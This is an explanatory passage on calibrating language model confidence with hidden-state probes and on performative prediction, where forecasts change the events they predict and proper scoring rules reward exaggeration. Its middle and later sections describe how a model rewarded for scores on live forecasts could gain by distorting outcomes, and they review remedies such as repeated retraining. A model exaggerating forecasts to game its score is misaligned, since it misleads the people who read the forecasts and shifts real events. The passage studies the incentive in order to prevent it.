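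Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a larger difference on factual questions. On one test, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUC of 0.812, while a probe trained on different questions had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUC of 0.913. They then replaced the stated confidence in the original model's responses with the probe's estimate and trained a base model to imitate the result. On unfamiliar tests, this reduced ECE from 0.542 to 0.113. Because the model learns by imitation, the training does not reward deliberate mistakes.

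The probes mostly detect which questions a model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUC was only about 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking the model's most common answer. Training a model to state such a number can therefore help users judge when to be careful, but it does little to help them find a better answer.

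### When the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in a 1956 paper. The assumption fails if, for example, a newspaper forecasts a bank run and its readers withdraw their money because of the forecast.

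Suppose that when the newspaper states a probability p, the true probability of the run becomes

0.5 + s(p − 0.5),

where s measures the forecast's influence. If the newspaper says 50%, the probability is 50%, so that forecast is calibrated for any s. For s below 1 it is the only calibrated forecast. The expected Brier score is

0.25 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)².

If s is below 0.5, the best forecast is the honest 50%. If s is above 0.5, the score improves as the forecast moves away from 50% in either direction. The table shows the results for s = 0.8.

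| Forecast | Resulting probability | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The newspaper's calibration gets slightly worse, but its refinement error is much lower because it has made the event more predictable by causing it. A lower refinement error would normally be a sign of better information, but the newspaper has learned nothing about the bank. A forecast of 0% would score just as well and would probably save the bank. The log score also rewards exaggeration, but its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, so the best high forecast is about 96%, which leads to a probability of about 87%.

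*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is general. It calls a forecast honest if it equals the probability that results from making it, and proves that for any strictly proper rule with smooth penalties, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%. A small departure from an honest forecast incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. But the departure also shifts the event's probability in direct proportion to its size, and a shift away from 50% makes the event easier to forecast. A little exaggeration therefore nearly always improves the expected score.

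Exaggerating can improve a forecaster's expected score even when the forecast has only a weak influence on the event. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%, and each percentage point of exaggeration raises the true probability by 0.2 points. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then 76.7%, which results in a true probability of 71.3%. In general, the best-scoring forecast for a yes/no event under the Brier score can differ from the resulting probability by up to half the strength of the influence, or 10 percentage points in this example. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities.

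### Possible remedies

For yes/no events, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this with penalties that rise exponentially with the forecast, but these are impractical. If the probability can move as much as the forecast does, keeping the error below about 0.7 percentage points requires penalties about 130,000 times larger near 67% than near 50%. Training with such a rule would give a model little incentive to be accurate near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

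*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes/no forecasts in a model that also allows audits. It constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

A developer can also keep the scoring rule and change what training optimizes. The developer collects outcomes under the current forecasts, treats their frequencies as fixed, trains the forecaster to match them, and repeats. With s = 0.8, a forecast of 90% produces a frequency of 82%, so the next forecast is 82%. The next two are 75.6% and 70.5%, and the forecasts approach the honest 50%. Each round rewards only accuracy about frequencies already observed, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. They also show that prediction markets end up close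 to honest forecasts if each trader has little weight.

This problem did not arise when the language models were trained on resolved questions, because their forecasts could not change events that had already happened. It could arise if developers rewarded a model for its score on live forecasts that people read. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the problems for future work.

More than one forecast may also be honest. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would be honest, because readers' reactions would make the stated probability correct. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so putting calibration first does not settle which one to publish. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, which is better than the 0.24 for 60%, but the bank's customers would certainly care whether the forecast was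 10% or 90%. Repeated retraining would lead to 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and to 90% from any above it.

Some researchers have proposed keeping the forecast from influencing the outcome by having the model predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This restores the usual incentive for honesty, but the forecast may no longer be correct once someone publishes it.
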